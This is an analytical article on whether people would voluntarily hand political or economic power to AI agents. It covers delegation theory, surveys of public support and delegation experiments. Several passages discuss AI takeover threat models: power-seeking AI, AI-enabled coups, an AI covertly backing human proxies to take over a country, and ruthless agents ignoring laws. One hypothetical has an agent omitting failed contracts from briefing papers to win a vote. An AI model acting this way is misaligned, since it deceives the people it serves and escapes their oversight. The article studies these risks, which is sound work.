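# Whether people would voluntarily hand political or economic power to persuasive AI agents

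## Deciding what counts as a voluntary handover of power

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions towards a goal rather than only answering questions. It can place an order, send a payment or run software, often taking many steps without a person stepping in. A voluntary handover of power happens when people choose to give such an agent authority over public or economic decisions and could have refused. Handovers could range from small ones, such as a city council letting an agent award its contracts, to large ones, such as a government letting agents set its budget.

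Much of the writing on dangerous AI deals with the seizure of power instead. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070 from AI systems that seek power in unintended ways at about 5%, and raised it a year later to more than 10%. That estimate covers AI systems disempowering people who have lost control of them, so it cannot be used as an estimate for voluntary handovers. The two overlap at the start, however, because in Carlsmith's argument people willingly deploy the systems, which they find attractive to use. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* describes how a few leaders could take over a state using an AI workforce loyal only to them. Power would then go to those leaders, without the consent of the people who lose it.

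### Power, delegation and authority

Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, follows Carlsmith in using "power" for roughly anything, such as money, that helps many kinds of agent pursue many kinds of goal. Philosophers call this power-to, and one party can gain it without anyone losing it. For example, a researcher who finds a cure for cancer gets rich, and the patients gain as well. Power-over is the ability to get others to do what they otherwise would not, and it need not disempower anyone either. Bales gives the example of a basketball coach who sets the training and picks the positions with the team's consent and for its good. Bales reserves "domination" for illegitimate power-over.

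An AI agent that earned a fortune would gain power, perhaps without anyone handing it over. A handover requires a person or body that used to decide a matter and no longer does.

People most often hand over power by delegating it, which means letting another party decide or act on their behalf, usually within limits. The party that delegates is called the principal. In the Google DeepMind paper *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) stress that delegation assigns authority and responsibility as well as dividing up a job, so somebody has to answer for the result. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) gives a modest example in which Alice lets an agent trade up to $50,000 between two set times. The permission then lapses, and Alice stays accountable throughout.

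*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the recognised right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions, which someone else may hold. Shareholders formally control a board, for example, but the board may in practice follow its top executives, who in turn approve whatever the divisions send up. In the paper's model, the principal has probability E of learning enough to judge the options, and the subordinate has probability e. An informed principal picks the option she prefers, while an uninformed one accepts an informed subordinate's proposal because she might do worse by choosing blindly.

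Suppose a purchasing officer studies one contract in ten closely enough to know the best bid (E = 0.1), while an AI agent does so for nine in ten (e = 0.9). The agent then decides (1 − E) × e = 81% of the contracts, even though the officer has all the formal authority. If the city gives the agent that authority and nothing else changes, its share rises to 90%. The extra nine points are the contracts that both know well enough to disagree about. So most of the control may already have moved to the agent before the public votes to hand it over.

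The model also explains why E tends to fall. The principal checks up to the point where the marginal cost of checking equals (1 − αe)B, where B is the value to her of her own best option and α is the fraction of B she can expect when the subordinate chooses. A better-informed subordinate (higher e) or one with closer aims (higher α) makes that expression smaller, so she checks less. Aghion and Tirole had human subordinates in mind, but this reasoning applies to any agent that often knows more than its boss. Their assumption that α is known may not hold for AI agents, and a principal who overrates how well an AI agent's aims fit her own will check too little.

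### Four levels of delegation

People often say "letting AI decide" for four quite different arrangements. Take a city with a procurement budget of $300 million a year.

| Level | What the agent does | Who holds formal authority | How the city takes it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | Ranks the bids for a road contract; an officer picks the winner | The officer | Stops asking |
| Executor | Sends out tenders, checks invoices and places small orders under the council's rules | The council and its officers | Changes the rules or cancels the agent's access |
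| Final say | Awards every contract; no official signs | The agent, under an ordinance | Repeals the ordinance by ordinary majority |
| Irrevocable final say | Awards every contract under a charter clause that the council has no power to repeal | The agent | Has no lawful route |

Two other scales measure how much a person takes part while the work goes on, but not whether the person can end the arrangement. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) sorts agents by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. Even the observer keeps an emergency off-switch. An older scale by Sheridan and Verplank, summarised in *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026), has ten steps, from a human who makes and carries out every decision to a computer that acts alone and informs the human only if it decides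 to. A city could, for example, try a fully autonomous agent for a month, or be permanently unable to drop one that asks permission for everything.

The table shows formal authority, but the actual arrangement may belong a row or two further down. If the officer approves every ranking unread, the adviser in practice has the final say. *Types of Handoff to AIs* (Kokotajlo, 2026) counts this as a "decision-handoff", even with a human still technically in the loop. It distinguishes this from a "trust-handoff", in which the AI systems could do serious harm if they chose to and people rely on them not to. A programmer who lets an AI write most of a codebase has made a small trust-handoff while still deciding what to build. One commenter on the essay objected that both ideas are vague, since a company's employees could wreck it if they all decided to, yet nobody would say that the shareholders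 had handed off trust. The commenter also doubted that anyone would ever make a decision that felt like handing off trust. This second doubt seems right, and it is a reason to look for gradual handovers as well as ones people explicitly vote for.

The simplest check for drift is to count how often the human changes the agent's proposal. A low count can indicate drift, but it can also mean that the agent gives good advice. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for mixed teams of people and AI, therefore recommends also recording false acceptances, which are errors that reviewers let through. An officer who rarely overrules the agent has real authority only if they catch its bad proposals. *HAIF* also warns that organisations under productivity pressure delegate more and more without reversing it, so it recommends that teams be able to hand any task back to a person easily and without stigma.

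Revocability is how easily the principal can take authority back, and it comes in degrees. Aghion and Tirole describe "contingent delegation", in which the principal loses a lot by overruling the agent and so does it only when leaving things alone would lose more. Their political example is a president whom a legislature can remove by impeachment. For software, *Delegation Rights* (2026) sets a stricter standard: revocation should cancel the agent's credentials and stop any automated action still pending, and a scheme without effective revocation starts to look like a transfer of the account. The city would also need somebody able to do the buying afterwards. If it has closed its purchasing office, the arrangement may be closer to the bottom row than to the one above, even if the council can repeal the ordinance in an evening.

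Taking back authority is also different from undoing what the agent did with it. Tomašev and colleagues class a financial trade or a sent email as irreversible and a drafted email as reversible. A city that dismisses its agent can still owe money on a twenty-year contract the agent signed.

### When consent is voluntary

Simmons (1998, *Forms and conditions*) says in an encyclopedia entry on consent that binding consent must be free of coercion, undue influence, exploitation and unfair bargaining advantage. A clear case of a voluntary handover is an informed choice, where the councillors have seen the agent's error record and an estimate of what going back would cost, and the city carries on as before if they vote no. Persuasion alone does not make the choice involuntary. A vendor or the agent itself can argue hard for the agent, as long as they give true reasons that the councillors can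 check.

Now suppose that the agent wrote the briefing papers for the vote and left out the contracts that went badly. The councillors were free to refuse, but they did not choose what they got. If they would have voted differently had they known about those contracts, the city has transferred its authority without valid consent. This test is more workable than asking whether the agent meant to mislead them. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) gives a reason to leave intent out: it defines AI persuasion without requiring intent, because a system can change a user's beliefs even when its designers wanted nothing of the kind. Its example is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who became convinced that the company's LaMDA chatbot was sentient.

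A handover is harder to classify when the AI is hidden. *Slightly Super Persuasion Will Do* describes an AI that gains power by picking human proxies and helping them take over a country. Voters in that scenario may freely back the proxy, but they never consent to giving the AI power.

People disagree most about whether a handover made under competitive pressure is voluntary. Kokotajlo suggests that leaders in an arms race might put AI systems in charge of strategy because the other options look worse, and *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* likewise describes fear of a rival laboratory or a rogue AI as a likely motive. No one has threatened these leaders into handing over power. On one philosophical view, a choice is still not voluntary if the person makes it only because every alternative is unacceptable. On another view, consent is invalid only when somebody has wronged the chooser,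 for instance with a threat, and a hard market does not count as a wrong.

Estimating what refusal would cost helps to judge whether a handover is voluntary. If the neighbouring cities' agents buy asphalt 4% more cheaply, the council can refuse and pay the difference, so a handover is voluntary on either view. It is much more doubtful whether a contractor that would go bankrupt within a year without an agent hands over power voluntarily. Pressure also requires a different remedy from manipulation. Honest briefing papers would correct the manipulated vote, but a council under pressure may hand over power even when fully informed, and then only an agreement among the rivals would change the result.

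The council agrees, but residents who voted against it also live with the outcome, so any claim that a handover was voluntary should name the group that chose it. Simmons notes that most legal systems will not enforce an agreement to become a slave, even if the person made it willingly. The irrevocable grant of a city's budget in the bottom row of the table is far less serious, but it raises a related doubt because it also binds future voters who never had the chance to refuse.

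### Three claims and what follows from them

The worry about voluntary handover rests on three claims. The willingness claim is that people would give AI agents real political or economic power, because an agent persuaded them or because they expected to gain. The institutions claim is that laws, courts, elections and rival officials would not restrain an agent that had power and was willing to ignore them. The competition claim is that the agents that succeed would be ruthless, keeping promises and obeying laws and norms only when that served their own goals.

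The conclusion that people will voluntarily hand power to ruthless, unrestrained agents requires all three claims, but weaker conclusions require only one. The willingness claim alone supports the forecast that AI agents will come to make many public and commercial decisions. If the institutions claim is true, any ruthless agent in office is dangerous, whether it was elected or got in by fraud. If the competition claim is true, honest agents will lose business to ruthless ones even if every council keeps the final say, because agents that only carry out decisions also compete.

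Removing any one of the claims changes the argument. If people were unwilling to hand over power, an agent would have to seize it, which is Carlsmith's subject. If institutions do hold, a ruthless agent in office might behave much like a ruthless company with a good regulator, and obey because it would lose too much by disobeying. Bales similarly argues that an agent might do better by trading with people than by coercing them, because humans would retaliate against force, perhaps with AI systems of their own. Without the competition claim, the outcome depends on the character of the particular agent, which might or might not abuse its position. An essay from Forethought argues for deliberately handing over power to AI systems that reflect well on moral questions.

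Anyone who wants a number should estimate the probability of each claim assuming the earlier ones are true, as Carlsmith does with a six-step argument. Multiplying made-up probabilities of 60%, 50% and 40% gives 12% for the full conclusion. Estimating each claim separately would give the wrong result because the claims affect each other. For example, a few notorious ruthless agents might discourage councils from delegating, while fierce competition might push them to do it. The estimate also has to be for a specific level in the table, since someone happy to have an AI adviser may be appalled at giving an AI an irrevocable final say.

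An assessment of a given case starts with the willingness claim, because the rest of the argument matters little if nobody would hand anything over. The evidence to check is, in order, what people say in surveys, what they do in experiments when they can delegate, and the offices and board seats that AI systems already hold. The next questions are how strongly AI persuades, how much persuasion a transfer of power would need, and whether the arguments for a deliberate handover are good enough to convince people without deception. The institutions claim and the competition claim follow. The last check is whether people could take the power back, which determines how much harm a mistake in the earlier checks would do.

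## Reading surveys on giving AI authority

Depending on the survey, between 4% and 55% of people say they would let AI take over public decisions. The surveys cover different countries and years, but much of the variation comes from differences in the questions. Some pollsters ask whether an AI could decide better than a politician, some whether algorithms should hold seats in parliament, and a few whether an AI should decide alone. A percentage is therefore of little use without the exact question, which shows whether people were considering an AI that gives advice, carries out decisions or has the final say.

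### Trusting a chatbot and wanting it in charge

The Global Dialogues is a recurring online survey of about 1,000 people across some 70 countries, run by the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project. In the ninth round, 36.6% of the 1,103 participants agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their elected representatives. When asked how they would most like their community to handle its decisions, only 3.7% chose an AI deciding for them, while 49.7% chose an AI that helps them understand the issues while they decide. So at least about nine in ten of the people who thought AI could make better decisions did not choose to have it decide.

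The 3.7% overstates people's hostility to AI, though, because only 8.4% chose to have a human decide for them. Most participants wanted to make the decision themselves, which may be feasible for a village playground but not for a national budget. Of the 12.1% who would let a human or an AI decide for them, three in ten (roughly 40 of 130 people) picked the AI. Such a small group is a weak guide, but the comparison is closer to the choice a voter would face between an AI agent and an official. CIP warns that its sample is not representative. It recruits participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys, and 67% of them were under 35.

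CIP's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* reports a much higher figure that is quoted more often, with 58% of people trusting AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. The summary doesn't give the question behind this figure, so people may not have been asked to compare the two directly. It also reports that nearly the same share, 55%, simply trust chatbots. CIP's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* makes the same claim in a heading, but the text below it is about whether AI could make better decisions than representatives. For faith and community leaders, CIP compared the share of people who trusted them with the share who trusted chatbots.

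Separate figures for trust in chatbots and trust in representatives don't show how many people trust chatbots more. Suppose that 55 people in 100 trust chatbots and 30 trust their representatives. The number who trust chatbots but not their representatives could be anywhere from 25, if all 30 also trust chatbots, to 55, if none of them do. So the 58% is safest to read as a sign that many people trust chatbots. Even a survey that asked people to compare the two directly would not measure how many want to be governed by a chatbot, since someone may trust a chatbot's account of a tax bill over an MP's and still want the MP to cast the vote.

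### Questions about parliaments and officials

IE University in Spain has surveyed Europeans about technology since 2019, and two of its surveys led to headlines about replacing politicians. According to IE University's *One in four Europeans favor Artificial Intelligence making policy decisions over politicians*, a quarter of people in eight countries in 2019 would prefer AI to make important decisions about running their country. The share was a third in Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. In 2021, IE University found that 51% of Europeans favoured replacing parliamentary seats with algorithms.

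The 2019 and 2021 surveys asked different questions, so the results don't show that support doubled in two years. The 2019 question had AI making national decisions instead of politicians, while the 2021 question gave an algorithm a seat in parliament, where it might sit among human members and be outvoted by them. The university's 2021 headline omitted this difference and said that one in two Europeans wanted to replace their MPs with robots. In the United Kingdom, support hardly changed, from about a third in 2019 to 31% in 2021.

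The latest edition, IE University's *European Tech Insights* (2025), has no question on replacing politicians, but two of its questions concern economic authority. It surveyed 3,010 people in ten countries in October 2025. Of these, 90.3% preferred a human boss who sometimes makes mistakes to a flawless AI boss, and 81.2% would not let an AI manage their personal finances, such as savings and investments. The share who would let it ranged from 7.6% in the Netherlands to 29.3% in Estonia. The Dutch figure is striking because a third of Dutch respondents had preferred AI for national decisions six years earlier. Opinion may have soured since then, but people also find it easier to support a bold change in government than to risk their own savings.

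The highest recent support for AI in public office comes from Russia. In May 2026, Gazeta.Ru published a poll by the recruitment site SuperJob in which 55% of economically active Russians favoured algorithms doing the work of state officials (21% definitely and 34% on balance). In the same poll, 54% favoured giving some deputies' seats to algorithms that would analyse data about voters to defend citizens' interests. The wording of that question included an argument for the proposal and none against it. The answers for and against also add up to 100% on both questions, so people with no opinion either picked a side or weren't counted.

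In *Democracy by algorithm?*, Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2025) ran a cleaner test by asking the same people about two versions of the idea. In November 2024 they asked 990 people in the United Kingdom and 2,117 in Japan how far they would support "AI supporting parliamentarians to take better decisions" and "AI or robots taking decisions for politicians", on a scale from 1 (do not support at all) to 5 (support completely). AI support for parliamentarians scored 2.12 on average in the UK and 2.48 in Japan. AI or robots deciding for politicians scored 1.40 and 2.21, and nearly four in five UK respondents gave that option the lowest score.

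That result is hard to reconcile with the 2019 finding that a third of Britons preferred AI. One reason may be that choosing between AI and politicians lets people express a low opinion of politicians, which rating AI alone does not. The mention of robots may also have discouraged some people. For a British figure, the 2024 survey deserves more weight because it is newer and its question is published, but it left out everybody who answered "don't know".

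### How support changes with the level of delegation

Comparisons between levels are most reliable within one survey, where the sample and date stay the same. For example, Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports a July 2026 survey of 5,154 American adults about the use of AI in decisions on hiring, loans, college admission, parole and priority for medical procedures. Fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision on any of these without human supervision, and between 45% and 54% wanted no AI involvement.

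| Survey | AI assists | AI decides |
|---|---|---|
| CIP, community decisions in 69 countries | 49.7% | 3.7% |
| Rutgers, hiring in the United States | 34% | Under 10% |
| Pickering and colleagues, UK parliament, average from 1 to 5 | 2.12 | 1.40 |
| Pickering and colleagues, Japanese parliament, average from 1 to 5 | 2.48 | 2.21 |

Support drops in every row, although only slightly in Japan. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviews 251 studies and likewise reports that people are friendlier to AI that adds to human abilities than to AI that replaces human judgement. The pattern predates today's chatbots. *Artificial Intelligence for Political Decision-Making in the European Union* (Starke and Lünich, 2020) reports an online experiment in which people judged EU decisions made by politicians, by AI or by both together. People tended to see AI as illegitimate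 when it decided alone. They rated the mixed arrangement about as highly as politicians alone for its process and results, but not for how much say it gave citizens.

Some arrangements fall between advice and full control, such as giving AI a few seats in parliament or letting an AI score count for a quarter of a decision. Support for parliamentary seats (51% and 54%) is higher than the support for mere advice in the table, so these surveys cannot all be measuring the same attitude on the same scale. The figures still suggest that people will accept an AI with real votes as long as humans keep most of them. In the CIP survey, 33.0% would prefer a quick answer from an AI that applied existing rules over a longer meeting in person, an arrangement that corresponds to the executor level.

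People seem to resist giving AI the final say mainly for reasons other than fear of errors. CIP asked participants to assume that AI decides more accurately than humans, and 70.6% still said it should never set a criminal sentence, while 65.8% said it should never decide the rules everyone lives under. One popular reason was that humans, unlike the AI, have to live with the decision. Many of these people would probably still object even if AI performed better. But about a third of participants did not rule out letting AI make the rules, far more than the 3.7% who wanted an AI to decide for their community.

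Questions about everyday tasks show a weaker version of the same pattern. Between April and July 2026, *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI before. For each of nine tasks, such as booking travel or managing money, participants said how much they would want an AI to do if it could do the whole task. Only 15.0% of the answers were "the entire amount" and 16.0% were "none", with the rest in between. For personal finance, 17.0% would hand over the entire task.

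Wheeler and colleagues call the usual preference "bounded autonomy", in which the AI does much of the work while a person stays involved or keeps the last word. One participant, for example, wanted an agent to find appointment times but to ask before confirming any. Their evidence that people want the last word is weaker than the term implies. When people described in their own words how the AI should work, only 8.8% of the answers explicitly reserved approval, choice or a veto for the person, while 48.0% asked the AI to carry out the task itself. Some people may take their veto for granted and not think to mention it. Others may not care much about having one for a travel booking, which would make it easier for an AI to move gradually from carrying out tasks to having the final say.

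### Why a dislike of AI does not settle the matter

In American polls from autumn 2026, most respondents were worried about AI in general. In the AP-NORC poll reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), 64% said AI development is too fast and 8% said it is too slow. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival.

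How many people rate AI negatively depends partly on whether they can choose a middle answer. In an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, covered in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 57% called AI bad for society and 42% called it good. Gallup (2026) also let people say that AI does equal amounts of harm and good. 52% chose that answer, and 39% said AI does more harm than good.

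Teslo (2026), in *Building an unpopular world*, reports a poll about the kind of future that a voluntary handover might be meant to bring about. Blue Rose Research presented just over 2,000 US adults with the hopeful futures that AI companies describe, such as a world without work. Even so, 67% viewed a future run by AI negatively, 68% wanted humans to make all major decisions, and 59% rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI. Some of Blue Rose's work has a political purpose. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) criticised an earlier AI survey by the firm, whose last slide was about finding the messages that most increase support for Democrats. This is a reason to be careful with the exact percentages, but the AP-NORC result on human control is consistent with the overall finding.

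Judging by these polls, Americans would currently be unlikely to vote to give an AI agent the final say over something important. The polls are a much poorer guide to whether people would accept smaller steps. Half of the respondents in the ABC poll said AI was good for them personally, even though most thought it bad for society. According to Rutgers, the share of Americans who had used a major AI tool rose from 50% in November 2024 to 72% in summer 2026, while the share confident that AI acts in the public interest stayed at 46%. In a March survey by the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), 51% used AI for research but only 21% trusted its information most or almost all of the time. People evidently start using tools they do not fully trust, so a city could adopt an AI adviser, and then stop checking its advice, without public opinion ever becoming favourable.

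### Trust in AI or distrust of politicians

Pickering and colleagues found no sign that people who trust their government less are keener on AI taking decisions in place of politicians. In the UK, trust in government had no detectable relation to support for AI in this role. In Japan, people who trusted the government more were slightly more supportive, by 0.05 points for each extra point of trust on a seven-point scale. Pickering and colleagues also cite German research by König in which people with populist views were sceptical of AI in politics. These findings don't support the explanation that Diego Rubio, head of IE University's research centre, offered when the university published its 2019 result. He said the result probably reflected growing mistrust of governments and politicians.

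The government usually buys a public AI agent, configures it and decides what data it sees, which may be why distrust of government does not push people towards AI. One opponent in the SuperJob poll predicted that new officials with access to the settings would simply replace the old ones. American survey results by party also fit this explanation. Rutgers found that between late 2024 and August 2026, confidence in AI to act in the public interest fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans. The presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican during that period, but other things changed too, so this is only suggestive.

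Distrust of politicians still influences some answers. Supporters in the SuperJob poll said that AI does not take bribes and would at least be honest. This distrust probably affects answers to any question that compares AI with politicians, which would help explain why 36.6% rate AI above their representatives while so few want it to decide. In the CIP survey, 48.7% said that a main obstacle to having a say in community decisions was that their view would change nothing. Yet people in that survey mostly wanted help taking part, and few wanted to replace the people in charge.

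Trust in AI is a better explanation. Wheeler and colleagues found that, for everyday tasks, each extra point of trust in the agent was associated with 0.47 points more willingness to delegate, both measured on five-point scales. Trust was the strongest predictor in their model. However, their sample was unusually keen on AI, with 61.9% holding a positive view, and the survey cannot show whether trust makes people more willing to delegate or people who like AI rate both highly.

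The effect is much smaller for political authority. In the UK data, each extra point of agreement that AI is beneficial, on a seven-point scale, went with 0.08 points more support for AI taking decisions. Moving the average Briton from 4.29 to 7 on that scale would raise support from 1.40 to about 1.6 out of 5, which is still firm opposition. The whole model, including age, ideology and fear of AI, explained only 13% of the variation between people. Trust in AI is also low on ethics and impartiality, which public decisions need most. In a spring survey of 1,099 US citizens, YouGov (2026) found that 23% trusted AI a great deal or a fair amount to make ethical decisions and 32% to make unbiased ones.

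Support for an actual proposal may depend more on its details than on either attitude. Pickering and colleagues describe a British experiment by Horvath and others that varied the features of AI-based public services. Support rose when a service was accurate and transparent and gave people an easy way to appeal, and it fell when private companies were involved. A city that runs its own procurement agent and hears appeals would therefore start with more support than one that hands the job to a vendor.

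### Wording a question about the final say

A useful survey question includes what the agent would decide, who decides now, and whether anyone could overrule the agent or end the arrangement. For the city with the $300 million procurement budget, pollsters could ask: "City officials now choose who wins the city's contracts. In a one-year trial, an AI agent's choices cost 4% less than the officials' choices and drew no more complaints. The council proposes to let the agent award every contract, with no official able to overrule it. A later council could end the arrangement by an ordinary vote. Would you vote for this, vote against it, or are you not sure?"

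The survey should then randomly assign each respondent one of several versions that differ only in the level of delegation. In one version, the agent recommends a winner and an official decides. In another, the agent's score counts for 25% and the officials' scores for 75%. A further version adds a sentence stating that no later council could end the arrangement. The fall in support between the ordinary grant and the permanent one measures how much people value being able to take power back. If support hardly falls, people either do not care about revocability or did not notice the sentence, so the survey should also check that they remember it.

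Another version should replace the AI agent with a private firm of human experts that has the same powers and the same record. As CIP's results show, without this version the pollster cannot tell people who object to AI from people who object to anyone deciding unchecked. It would also help if, for half the sample, the pollster dropped the sentence about the 4% saving, because a favourable trial result is itself persuasion and some real proposals will not have one.

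Small samples can make these comparisons too imprecise to be useful. If 500 people answer each version and support is around 20%, the difference between two versions has a margin of error of about five percentage points. A three-point gap could then easily be due to chance, but a gap as large as the one between 34% and under 10% in the Rutgers survey would be well outside the margin. Whatever the sample size, people risk little by answering, so a forecast should rest more on what they do when they can delegate and have something to lose.

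## Testing what people do when they can delegate to an AI

Given the option, many people let an AI choose a single move or answer for them, but they tend to prefer arrangements that leave them the final say. Each experiment tests only one kind of delegation, so its result applies to a real case only if the AI has a similar role there.

### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Psychologists reported two apparently opposite results before chatbots became common. In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people who had watched a statistical model make forecasts became less willing to stake their pay on it, even if they had seen it beat a human forecaster. They called this "algorithm aversion". Logg, Minson and Moore reported "algorithm appreciation" in 2019, after finding that people gave the same numerical advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm rather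 than a person.

Two differences explain much of the conflict. People in the aversion experiments had seen the model make mistakes, while those in the appreciation experiments mostly had not. The aversion experiments also made people choose between the model's forecast and a human's, whereas the appreciation experiments let them combine the advice with their own estimate and choose the final number. AIhub's *Benefits and control influence the acceptance of automated decision making* (2023) describes a Dutch study that similarly found that people say they want to avoid algorithms, but in concrete situations mostly consider what they stand to gain and how much control they keep.

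In the city procurement example, an AI adviser that ranks bids resembles the appreciation experiments, and an AI agent that chooses the winning bid resembles the aversion experiments. A council might follow the adviser's rankings for years and still refuse to let it choose the winner after one badly chosen contract made the news.

### How trust carries over between tasks

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) gave 240 people 30 decisions each, spread over grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. For each item, people either accepted the AI's answer or relied on their own. The researchers scripted the AI's answers to have a fixed accuracy in each task. People decided whether to delegate mainly by how accurate they thought the AI was, and less by how confident they were in themselves.

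Those beliefs partly carried over from one task to the next. Someone whose estimate of the AI's accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task began the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher, before seeing any results. An agent that checks invoices well would likewise be trusted somewhat more to award contracts before it had awarded any. Participants also revised their beliefs only about half as fast as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, prescribes. If a good agent became worse, the person who delegated to it would probably be slow to react.

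That is hard to reconcile with algorithm aversion, in which people who see a model make a few errors lose more trust in it than they should. People may react slowly to small errors in routine work and sharply to a conspicuous failure, but neither experiment tested this.

### Keeping the last word

Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*, compared an AI that advises with one that acts alone. In their experiment, 243 people in groups of three traded coloured chips that were worth different amounts to different players. Everyone played three games, each with a different kind of help from the same language model. The Advisor suggested a move that the player could change, the Coach commented on the player's own plan, and the Delegate made a move that the player could not veto. Players chose at each turn whether to use the AI, and their opponents could not see whether they had.

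When asked which AI they would want next time, 44% of participants chose the Advisor, 19% the Delegate, 15% the Coach and 21% none. Yet when the Delegate was the only AI available, they used it for an average of 48.5% of their own offers, not far below the 54.9% for the Advisor. When they did ask the Advisor for an offer, they sent about 71% of its suggestions unchanged, so in effect it decided most of those offers.

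Zhu and colleagues argue that players got worse results because they wanted to keep control. On a scale where 1 is the best possible result, groups with access to the Delegate scored 0.084 higher than human-only groups, which averaged 0.537. But that difference is not statistically significant after correcting for testing three kinds of help, and the gain to each individual was smaller and just as uncertain. Players also did not learn from the instructions that the AI traded better than people do. Preferring the Advisor was therefore reasonable, and a council that had seen the AI's good track record might choose differently.

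In *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2022) tested delegation in a game about avoiding a shared loss. Each member of a six-person group received 40 units of money and had ten rounds to pay into a common pot. If the pot fell short of 120 units, everyone had a 90% chance of losing whatever they had kept. Some participants had to pick one of five simple programs to play for them, and others set the rules of a program themselves. Neither could take back control once play had begun. Thirteen of the 15 groups that picked a program and 7 of the 8 that set their own rules reached the target, compared with 8 of the 12 groups that played directly.

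Most participants nevertheless said they would rather play for themselves next time, although those who had written their own rules were more willing to delegate again. A follow-up study suggests there is a practical reason to play directly, beyond a liking for control. Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2025), in *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision*, tested 460 people in groups of four with a 50% risk of loss. When players could choose among five contributions in each round, 91% of the groups playing directly reached the target, compared with only about half of the delegating groups. With three possible contributions, both kinds of group did about equally well. The programs often missed the target narrowly because nobody could adjust them during the game.

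People are more open to an algorithm when they would not have been making the decision anyway. In *Ruled by Robots*, Chugunova and Luhan (2024) let participants choose whether a human or an algorithm would redistribute earnings among them. In the working-paper version, over 60% chose the algorithm, and worries about human bias did not explain the choice. But participants rated the human's decisions more favourably. They reacted very negatively to any division that fitted no principle of fairness, according to the Max Planck Institute for Innovation & Competition (2022).

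Voters are usually in the position of Chugunova and Luhan's participants, because someone else sets the budget regardless of their preferences. Officials are more like the chip traders, because they would have to give up their own decisions. An AI agent might therefore meet more resistance from officials than from the public, though that could change once it makes an unfair decision.

### Following an adviser that is always wrong

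An adviser's influence is harmless if people stop listening when the advice is bad. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people do this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* In the first of four experiments, 123 students answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with OpenAI's language model GPT-4.5. The researchers told the model to argue for the correct answer in all of the first four conversations with some students, and for a wrong answer in all four with others. After each conversation, the students saw the correct answer.

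In the fifth conversation, the model always argued against the student's answer. It persuaded 95% of students after giving four correct answers, and still persuaded 61% after giving four wrong ones. The researchers had chosen a question the student felt unsure about, so about 40% might have switched by chance. Even so, many students followed the model just after seeing it get four answers wrong in a row.

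Without feedback, people did not learn which assistants to trust. Jones and colleagues report that people who saw the correct answers followed helpful assistants 67% of the time and unhelpful ones 21%. People who did not see the answers followed helpful assistants 38% of the time and unhelpful ones 48%. When an assistant was wrong, participants rated honest error and deliberate deception as about equally likely, although the researchers had instructed the model to mislead them. Persuasion was lower than in the first experiment, partly because some of the later experiments tested people on questions they felt sure about.

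A city council that delegated to an AI would often be closer to the people who got no feedback on its decisions. The council may take ten years to learn that a road contract was bad, and nobody sees how the losing bidder would have done. Anyone assessing a real case should therefore find out how soon the principal learns whether the agent's decisions were good, and from whom. If the only reports come from the agent, a long record of satisfied principals is weak evidence that it deserves their trust.

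### The bargaining penalty

People can follow an AI's advice and still treat it worse than a human when they have to share something with it. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, analysed the play of 2,234 people in the United States, drawn from 776 groups of three. Each group divided 12 points in each of ten rounds. Players moved around a grid where each cell was a possible split, and a split became final once at least two of the three had stayed on it for ten seconds, so two players could leave the third with nothing. A point was worth 25.5 pence at the start of a round and fell steadily to zero over two minutes. One randomly drawn round determined each player's bonus.

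The screen labelled each opponent "Human" or "AI", but every player was human, and nobody knew their own label. The instructions described the AIs as independent agents in some groups and as delegates acting for people in others.

In groups with both labels, players labelled AI earned an average of £0.725 a round and players labelled Human earned £0.879, a gap of about 18%. About 71% of the gap came from the worse terms AI-labelled players got in the deals they joined. Exclusion accounted for less of the gap, as AI-labelled players joined 83.5% of final deals and Human-labelled players joined 88.2%. The difference began with the opening offers. A Human-labelled player facing one opponent of each kind offered 3.3 points to the one labelled Human and 2.4 to the one labelled AI. The gap was nearly twice as large in groups with a Human majority as in groups with an AI majority. It did not clearly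 shrink over the ten rounds, and it appeared even in deals that all three players accepted.

This counts against an easy handover of power in two ways. An AI agent that tried to gain influence by making deals would start at a disadvantage that ten rounds of contact did not remove. People who openly sent an AI to bargain for them might also earn less, because the gap was about as large when the AI was described as a person's delegate (£0.148 a round) as when it was described as independent (£0.160). If the same proportional penalty applied elsewhere, the AI would have to bargain about 21% better than the person it represented to break even.

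The experiment did not test whether people would delegate, because nobody had that option. It also had no AI that could bargain unusually well, and no player could argue for an offer in words. Most importantly, the players were sharing money with a supposed AI, not giving it authority. Someone who thinks a machine has no use for money might offer it very little and still be content to let it divide the pot, which would be consistent with Chugunova and Luhan's result.

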